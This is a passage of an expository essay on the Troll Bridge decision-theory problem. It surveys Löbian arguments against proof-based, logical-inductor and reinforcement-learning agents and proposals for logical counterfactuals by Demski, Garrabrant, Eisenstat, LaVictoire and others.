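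The rules also have similar purposes. The chicken rule prevents the agent from proving that it won't take a particular action, so that it can reason about every action. Exploration ensures that the agent has experience of each one.

Demski's exploring agent faces the bridge repeatedly and learns from the results. In a small share of rounds, it explores by flipping a coin to decide whether to cross. In the others, it follows the probabilistic chicken rule and then compares expected utilities, breaking ties at random. The troll for this agent blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses while exploring, because the agent is then crossing because of a coin flip and not because crossing is a good idea. The troll also blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent.

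The Löbian proof needs only a small change. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10 in a particular round, and suppose the agent crosses in that round. If PA is consistent, the agent expects −10 from crossing and knows that staying yields 0, so it must have crossed because it was exploring. The bridge explodes if the agent was exploring or if PA is inconsistent, so crossing yields −10 in either case. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10.

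The following calculation, which is not in Demski's post, shows how much the agent loses this way. Suppose the agent explores in 2% of rounds and so crosses at random in 1% of all rounds.

| What the agent does when not exploring | Safe crossings | Explosions | Average utility per crossing | Average utility per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cross | 98% of rounds | 1% of rounds | about 9.8 | 9.7 |
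| stay | none | 1% of rounds | −10 | −0.1 |

Either habit would look right to an agent that had it. An agent that usually crosses gets high utility from crossing, while one that usually stays sees an explosion every time it crosses. The Löbian proof leads the agent to usually stay, and the agent's later experience then seems to confirm the proof.

Demski calls the result a "catch-22". Agents need something like the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. But the rule also lets an agent cross for a bad reason, and the new proof depends on that possibility.

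### Agents that do not know every consequence of their beliefs

So far the agent has been certain of everything PA proves, which no real reasoner could be. Demski says the argument only requires the agent to believe the proofs it finds and eventually find the Löbian one.

A commenter doubted that both conditions could hold together. If the box in the proof means "provable in PA", the agent may not have found the proof yet, so it may still think crossing is better. If the box means "provable within the agent's search", the ordinary version of Löb's theorem does not apply. Demski replied that Critch's theorem for proofs of limited length should work instead. He conceded that this requires further assumptions, because a limited search might not find the right proof.

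*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-developed model of such a reasoner. Its algorithm, a logical inductor, assigns probabilities to all the statements of a formal language, such as that of PA, and refines them over time. The algorithm is computable, and the statements include claims about its own probabilities. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market where programs called traders buy and sell shares in statements. A share pays $1 if its statement turns out to be true.

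*Troll Bridge* applies this to an agent that uses a logical inductor's probabilities to choose the action with the highest expected utility, and sometimes explores. According to the post, such an agent may cross successfully for a long time, get +10 on almost every attempt and apparently learn that the bridge is safe. But it stops crossing when it finds the Löbian proof, because a proof outweighs any amount of experience.

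### How firm the claim about logical inductors is

The post omits the proof for logical inductors, saying only that it is more complicated than the others. Demski had sketched a proof two years earlier in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017). He credited Eisenstat with the main ideas and said he had not checked the sketch in detail.

The agent in the sketch makes each decision in two steps. In round n, it uses the inductor's beliefs at an early time f(n) to choose a policy, a program that specifies how to act on the inductor's later beliefs. Crossing yields 10, or 0 if the agent is exploring, and staying yields 5.

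1. Suppose that by time f(n) the inductor has a proof that crossing in round n yields 0.
2. If n is large enough, the inductor's beliefs at that time roughly agree with the proof. A policy of staying therefore looks better than a policy of crossing.
3. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring. The bridge explodes, and crossing does yield 0.
4. So for every large enough n, if there is an early proof that crossing yields 0, then crossing yields 0. By Löb's theorem, the agent concludes that crossing yields 0 in all these rounds, and it stays except when exploring.

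Choosing the policy earlier only delays the failure. As long as f(n) keeps growing, the inductor eventually has time to find the proof.

Christiano replied in the comments that he did not believe the argument. He thought it needed more care about Löb's theorem and about what "large enough" means. As a test, he proposed a trader that starts with 90% of the market's money and is designed to make the agent cross. If that trader could keep the price of "crossing is safe" high after the proof appeared, step 2 would fail.

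abramdemski answered that this depends on the type of inductor. In one variant, a statement's probability jumps to 100% as soon as the inductor proves it, which would immediately defeat the rich trader. In another, the probability only rises quickly. He would have been surprised if this changed the result, but he could see how it might block the proof.

A follow-up post, *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018), examines both types and concludes that the variant with the jump "probably" ends up refusing to cross. For the standard inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues, it describes a loophole that appears to allow the same failure. The standard inductor limits each trader's bets according to how much the trader could lose. Once a statement is proved, a trader that buys shares in it cannot lose, so the limit no longer applies. Even a poor trader can then bet enough on the statement to outweigh the rich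 one. This provides the link from proof to belief that step 2 needs.

The same loophole may bring back spurious counterfactuals. The post's author strongly suspects that any logical inductor could come to prefer either bill in the five-and-ten problem, given a suitable order of proofs. If so, exploration does not solve that problem as easily as it seems to.

Neither post contains a complete proof, and the 2018 post is more cautious than the 2019 one. Failure seems likely for the variant with the jump. The standard inductor could plausibly fail too, but neither post shows that it must. The result also depends on the details of the market. The follow-up describes a modified inductor that follows proofs less strictly and seems able to keep crossing.

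### Why learning from rewards alone is different

A reinforcement learner, which adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives, also has to explore. A typical one does no logical reasoning, so it won't find a Löbian proof. But if a troll punishes it for crossing while it explores, it may never learn to cross.

Whether this happens depends on the learner's initial estimates. Suppose it first estimates that crossing is worth 5 and staying is worth 0. It crosses, usually receives 10, and keeps crossing. If its first estimate for crossing is −1, it crosses only when exploring. The bridge explodes each time, so the learner's estimate for crossing falls towards −10.

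Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved a result about value-based reinforcement learners, which estimate how good each action is. Such a learner can settle only on a policy that is "ratifiable", meaning that every action it chooses is optimal given that policy. On the bridge that explodes during exploration, usually crossing and usually staying are both ratifiable, because each action is best for an agent that usually takes it. The result therefore does not determine which policy the learner will adopt.

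Demski proposes two tests for a true Troll Bridge in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). The first is whether the agent refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs. The reinforcement learner's case fails this test, because the learner can cross if it starts with a high enough estimate of the value of crossing. Its refusal is an unfortunate but ordinary consequence of bad initial beliefs and misleading experience.

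A harsher troll could make every reinforcement learner fail by blowing up the bridge unless the agent already has a record of safe crossings. No agent could build such a record, because its first crossing would always end in an explosion. This version passes the first test but fails the second, which requires that the agent have a better option that it fails to take. Here it has none, so it is right to learn to stay away. In the original problem, the agent could cross and the bridge would hold.

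## Other ways to decide what an action would lead to

Proof-based agents and agents that use conditional probabilities both evaluate an action by adding it to what they know and working out what follows. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski calls this the inferential theory of counterfactuals, and he expects almost any version of it to fail on Troll Bridge. Several researchers have therefore looked for a different definition of what an action would lead to.

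### Comparing the lengths of proofs

At a MIRI workshop in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant suggested comparing proof lengths. He conjectured that if the shortest proof of "φ implies ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "φ implies not-ψ", then ψ is what would happen if φ were true. Most participants thought this had to be wrong, but their many attempts to refute it failed, and they nicknamed it the "Trolljecture".

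Garrabrant left the conjecture informal on purpose. "Much shorter" could mean half as long. He did not define what "really would happen" means, because a definition would solve many open problems in decision theory. He also did not specify a formal system, because he wanted to exclude counterexamples in which PA has no proof of "φ implies not-ψ" but a stronger theory has a short one.

In the five-and-ten problem, comparing proof lengths gives the right answer. Suppose the agent takes the $5 bill. A few lines of U's code are enough to prove that taking the $10 bill yields $10. To prove that it yields anything else, one must first prove that the agent leaves the $10 bill, which requires reasoning about how the agent chooses.

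Eisenstat's version of Troll Bridge, in which action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, refutes the conjecture. PA proves that action 1 yields 0, and it does not prove that action 1 yields anything else, because it cannot prove its own consistency. According to the conjecture, then, 0 is the genuine result of action 1. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* points out that the conjecture also implies that PA would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1.

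One possible defence is that counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows, so 0 might be the right answer for someone who reasons only in PA. Eisenstat doubted this, because such a person should be unsure whether action 1 yields 0.

### Reasoning from contradictory assumptions

Eisenstat's example comes close to the kind of case Garrabrant wanted to exclude, because PA with the axiom that PA is consistent has a short proof that action 1 yields 10. LaVictoire's revised conjecture, in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, makes use of that stronger theory. It starts from a set of axioms that may contradict each other and gives each statement ψ a value between 0 and 1:

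value of ψ = d(not-ψ) / (d(ψ) + d(not-ψ))

Here d is the length of the shortest proof from those axioms. If the shortest proof of ψ has 200 characters and the shortest proof of not-ψ has 1,800, the value of ψ is 0.9. Contradictory axioms prove every statement, but some of the proofs are much longer than others.

For Eisenstat's example, LaVictoire adds to PA the axioms that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. These contradict each other, because the first lets us prove that the agent takes action 2.

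1. There is a short proof that the agent gets 10. It takes action 1, PA is consistent, and the code of U does the rest.
2. A proof that the agent does not get 10 has to use the contradiction. It must establish Gödel's second theorem, infer that the agent's search fails, and conclude that the agent does not take action 1.
3. The second proof is longer, so "the agent gets 10" has a value near 1.

LaVictoire acknowledged that he might have missed a shorter proof. He expected the method to handle Fallenstein's version of Troll Bridge the same way.

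LaVictoire meant the values for an observer and made no claim about an agent that chooses by them. Provability logic could not model such an agent, because it has no measure of proof length. For "agent simulates predictor", he guessed that the values would be about one half and so give no guidance.

The method also depends on contradictions being hard to find. We can reason quite confidently about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because disproving that assumption takes a very long proof. If a contradiction follows quickly, every statement has a short proof and we learn little from the values. Yet before Russell found his paradox, mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently from naive set theory, whose axioms lead to a contradiction in a few lines.

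Eisenstat refuted the revised conjecture too. His second counterexample uses a version of the conjecture that assumes PA is sound, not just consistent. The counterexample involves a statement X that has neither a short proof nor a short refutation.

```
U():
    if A() is a: return 10 if X is true, otherwise 0
    otherwise: return 5

A():
    if X has a short proof: return a
    otherwise: return another action
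```

X has no short proof, so the agent takes the other action and gets 5. If we assume instead that it takes a, it follows quickly that X has a short proof, that X is true because PA is sound, and that the agent gets 10. The value of "the agent gets 10" is therefore near 1, even if X is false and action a would have yielded 0.

This is the same inference from an action back to its cause that made crossing look disastrous in Troll Bridge, but here it makes an action look too good. One commenter first defended the answer of 10, then recognised that it relied on this inference. The commenter still preferred proof lengths to the alternatives, because an agent needs to do a little reasoning from its action back to mathematical facts to recognise programs related to its own.

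### Prices in impossible worlds

*Counterfactual Induction* builds proof lengths into a logical inductor, the market that prices statements, to give definite answers about logically impossible worlds. Conditional probabilities are unreliable for such worlds because the inductor learns to give an impossible supposition a very low probability, and traders can then very cheaply manipulate any probability conditional on it. The post adds that people who ask what a shortage of Estonian lumber would do to pencil prices imagine the shortage and think about pencils, rather than dividing one probability by another.

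The post's first attempt takes a set of assumptions, A, and values a statement φ as follows:

value of φ = (length of the shortest contradiction from A and φ) / (length of the shortest contradiction from A alone)

If A alone leads to a contradiction in 1,000 characters, and A with φ does so in 100, then φ is worth 0.1. But if neither φ nor not-φ helps to derive the contradiction, both are worth 1. The final version therefore uses a slightly adjusted ratio only as an upper limit and adds four requirements:

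- Statements that propositional logic shows to be equivalent, given A, have the same value.
- The values of φ and not-φ add up to 1.
- A itself has value 1.
- "φ or ψ" is worth no more than φ and ψ together.

The author showed that some set of values meets the upper limit and the first three requirements, but had not managed to prove that any such set also meets the fourth.

These values need not be probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen, and every statement of the form "one of these three happens" is worth 1/2. There are four such statements, worth 2 in total. If their prices came from any probability distribution, they would add up to 3, so a trader who sold one share in each statement would collect 3 and owe only 2.

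*Counterfactual Induction* does not work through the five-and-ten problem or Troll Bridge, but its definition can be applied to both. For an agent that takes the $5, the assumption that it takes the $10 quickly contradicts "the utility is 0", so that statement gets a low value. In Troll Bridge, for the agent that tries crossing first, the assumptions are only PA and "the agent crosses". They are consistent and refute "the utility is +10", so that statement gets the value 0, and the market gives the same wrong answer as the proof-based agent. Adding the axiom that PA is consistent reverses the result, as it does for LaVictoire, but then someone has to know which axiom to add. These values also appear to fail on Eisenstat's example with X, because "the agent takes a" quickly contradicts "the utility is 0" whether or not X is true.

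### Changing the agent's output in a graph

Soares and Fallenstein consider a graph that contains logical facts as well as causes and effects, with one node for the output of the agent's algorithm. The agent removes the arrows that point into that node, sets the node to each possible action in turn, and follows the arrows that lead out of it.

With the right graph, this solves both problems. In the five-and-ten problem, setting the node to "take the $10" makes U return 10. Proofs about which bill the agent takes have no effect, because the cut removes the links that determine its choice. In Troll Bridge, no arrow leads from the agent's output to the consistency of PA, so PA stays consistent and crossing yields +10. The agent also gets the million in Newcomb's problem, because the graph has an arrow from its algorithm to the prediction.

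The hard part is drawing the graph, which takes more than finding exact copies of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the graph links the opponent to the agent's algorithm and to a separate source of randomness, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. If the graph omits the link to the agent's algorithm, the opponent's chance of cooperating is a fixed p, so cooperating is worth 2p, defecting is worth 2p + 1, and the agent defects.

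Proof search avoids this difficulty, but it has no equivalent of cutting an arrow in a causal graph. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that reasoning about what an action logically implies is the right way to formalise these counterfactuals, and they say a satisfactory general method may not exist.

In the discussion of *A new proposal for logical counterfactuals*, Eisenstat said he knew of only one proposal that defines such a graph and works on easy examples. That proposal puts the agent's decision first and lets it influence every other statement. The resulting graph succeeds wherever the proof-based agent succeeds, but it fails on his version of Troll Bridge because it treats everything that provably follows from the action as an effect of the action.

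A better graph needs some other order among mathematical facts. Eisenstat found it absurd that 417 × 596 = 248,532 should objectively come before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. Ordering facts by what the agent has learned so far does not give the right order either, because in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent has to consider alternatives to facts it already knows.

The proposal under discussion treated proof length as a kind of time, with longer proofs coming later. Daniel Satanove, another participant, objected that the scheme would probably work just as well if every proof of a simple sum were delayed by one step. He concluded that such an order describes how a particular agent learns theorems and is not a property of mathematics.

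### Leaving room to doubt a proof

The Löbian argument against a probabilistic agent breaks down if a proof of "crossing yields −10" might leave the agent unconvinced.

The modified logical inductor that seemed able to keep crossing limits how many shares each trader can buy. A rich trader who bets that the bridge is safe can therefore keep the price of that statement high even after someone proves the opposite. PA can no longer show that a proof of disaster would stop the agent from crossing, so it cannot show that such a proof would be correct. Löb's theorem does not apply, and the expected proof of disaster never appears. The agent crosses without ignoring any actual proof.

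Demski objects that leaving the link between proof and belief loose is unprincipled. A share in a proved statement is certain to pay $1, so anyone who buys it for 90 cents is certain to make 10 cents. The usual standards of good reasoning favour correcting the price, but an agent that always makes such corrections refuses to cross. Demski sees reasons to tighten the link, and no reason to leave it loose except that doing so happens to help on this bridge.

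Looseness also doesn't guarantee that the agent in the five-and-ten problem will value the $10 bill correctly. If the agent never becomes certain that it will leave the bill, its expected utility for taking it stays defined. But the agent calculates that expected utility from the small probability it still assigns to taking the bill, and the result may not reflect what the bill is worth.

An agent can also do without logical beliefs. A commenter on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* asked whether this would cause trouble for infra-Bayesian agents, which learn from hypotheses that only partly describe the environment. Demski thought it plausible that such agents handle problems like Troll Bridge well, because they eventually discard any hypothesis that leads them to fail, but that their success would not reveal the correct reasoning. The commenter suggested studying Troll Bridge with an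 infra-Bayesian modal logic and did not know what would result.

### Counterfactuals as separate beliefs

Demski's own proposal keeps full respect for logic and changes how the agent scores actions. The agent has a separate set of beliefs of the form C(A|B), meaning "if B happened, A would happen". It does not calculate them from proofs or conditional probabilities. In the most permissive version, they obey one axiom:

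C(A|B) and B together imply A

So if the agent believes that taking the $10 bill would yield $10, and takes it, then it must get $10. The axiom lets the agent test a counterfactual by acting on it, but it barely restricts the agent's beliefs about the actions it doesn't take.

Demski credits this view to Eisenstat, who presented Troll Bridge as an argument for it. Demski long resisted the view because he thought it needed an account of which counterfactuals are correct. He later compared it to probability theory, whose axioms rule out incoherent beliefs but don't determine how likely it is to rain tomorrow.

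In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can know that it will take one bill and still have a definite belief about what the other would yield, so it doesn't need a chicken rule. If it believes that the $10 bill would yield $10, it takes that bill. But the axiom also allows it to believe that the $10 bill would yield nothing, and it will discover the mistake only if it takes the bill. Demski wants the agent to experiment when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting. He rejects forced exploration because an agent that had to try everything would eventually press a button that destroys the world.

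On Troll Bridge, the change blocks one step of the proof. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10. An agent that uses conditional expectations must score crossing at −10, so it could cross only for a bad reason. Demski's agent may still believe that crossing would yield +10. It would then cross because crossing looked best, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. PA therefore cannot show that a proof of disaster would be correct, so Löb's theorem does not yield one. With no such proof, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing can also be +10.

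One reader objected that an agent acting against a proof about its own action has a bad reason for crossing. Demski answered that the agent never encounters such a proof. The conflict between its counterfactuals and its proofs arises only in the supposition at the start of the Löbian argument.

### What the agent can fail to learn

The single axiom is too weak for Newcomb's problem. Demski considers a repeated version with $1 in the small box, $10 or nothing in the large box, and a perfect predictor. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both. It can hold either of two views about the boxes:

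| | One-boxing would yield | Two-boxing would yield |
|---|---|---|
| The contents do not depend on the choice | $5 | $6 |
| The contents match the choice | $10 | $1 |
| What the agent receives if it makes this choice | $10 | $1 |

The second view is right about whichever choice the agent makes, yet the agent may never accept it. If the agent one-boxes and gets $10, the first view still fits, because on that view the large box was full and two-boxing would have yielded $11. The agent did not two-box, so no observation refutes this. In a logical inductor, a trader who had bet that two-boxing would yield $1 probably loses the money. An ordinary conditional bet would return the stake if its condition were false, so the trader would lose nothing on the action not taken and win on the one taken. Demski says this analysis still needs to be verified.

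### A bet against agents whose beliefs disagree

Demski gives another reason to constrain counterfactuals. If an agent's counterfactual expectation for an action differs from its conditional expectation, a bookmaker can arrange a Dutch book, a set of bets on which the agent loses money however things turn out. In the example above, an agent that takes the contents as fixed has a counterfactual expectation of $6 for two-boxing. Its conditional expectation is $1, because it knows that the predictor is perfect.

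1. Before the choice, the bookmaker offers a contract. If the agent two-boxes, the contract pays $6 minus whatever the boxes yield. If the agent one-boxes, it pays nothing.
2. The agent judges this bet by its conditional beliefs. It expects a payment of $5 with probability 1/2, so the contract is worth $2.50, and it pays $2.
3. At the moment of choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for $1. The agent now judges its options by its counterfactuals.
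4. If it considers two-boxing, it expects the boxes to yield $6 and the contract to pay nothing. If it considers one-boxing, the contract also pays nothing. It sells in both cases.
5. The agent has lost $1 whatever it does, and the bookmaker did not need to know which choice it would make.

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) make a related argument. In their first scenario, an agent that follows causal decision theory faces a single choice and loses money in expectation. They then extend the scenario to a Dutch book spread over time.

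Demski's argument requires the agent to give the action a positive probability. As he notes in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, an earlier version of the argument, the loss is proportional to that probability, so an agent loses little if its two expectations for a very unlikely action differ. A defender of causal decision theory can also say that a rational agent knows what it will do. Such an agent knows that it will two-box, and its two expectations for two-boxing agree, so the bookmaker has nothing to exploit.

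Demski replies that real agents are usually unsure of their choices and that a decision theory should give them good advice too. In a later paper, *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents that use conditional expectations would choose not to modify themselves. These agents are similarly uncertain, and can meaningfully suppose "I do a" because they do not yet know the details of their own policy. The paper does not discuss the five-and-ten problem or Troll Bridge.

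### Making the two kinds of belief agree

Demski concludes that counterfactual and conditional expectations should come to agree in situations the agent actually faces, but that no rule should force them to agree under every supposition. Requiring them to always match exactly would bring back the Löbian proof. Without any constraint, the agent could lose money to the bookmaker and might never learn how Newcomb's problem works.

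He has no finished theory that strikes this balance. One option is to add further axioms for C(A|B). Another is to trade conditional contracts directly. A contract on "an explosion, if I cross" would pay out if the agent crossed and the bridge exploded, and would return the stake if the agent stayed. The market would set its price directly instead of calculating it from the probabilities of crossing and of an explosion, so a proof that crossing leads to an explosion would not automatically fix the price. Traders who ignored such a proof would lose nothing if the bridge never exploded in practice.

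This means giving up the standard formula for conditional probability, P(A and B)/P(B), even where P(B) is above zero. Philosophers have questioned the formula as a definition, but Demski knows of none who reject it when P(B) is above zero. The agent would probably also need the chicken rule again, because a contract on an action of probability zero always returns its stake and so gives no information about that action. Demski thinks the rule would do no harm here. The agent could still have crossed because the contracts made crossing look good, so the troll's proof could not assume that the agent crossed for a bad reason.

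A troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever an agent crosses because its counterfactuals differ from its conditional expectations. Demski does not count this as a failure of his proposal. Agents that decide by conditional expectations refuse to cross, and the troll punishes all others, so nobody could cross safely and staying off the bridge would be the right choice.
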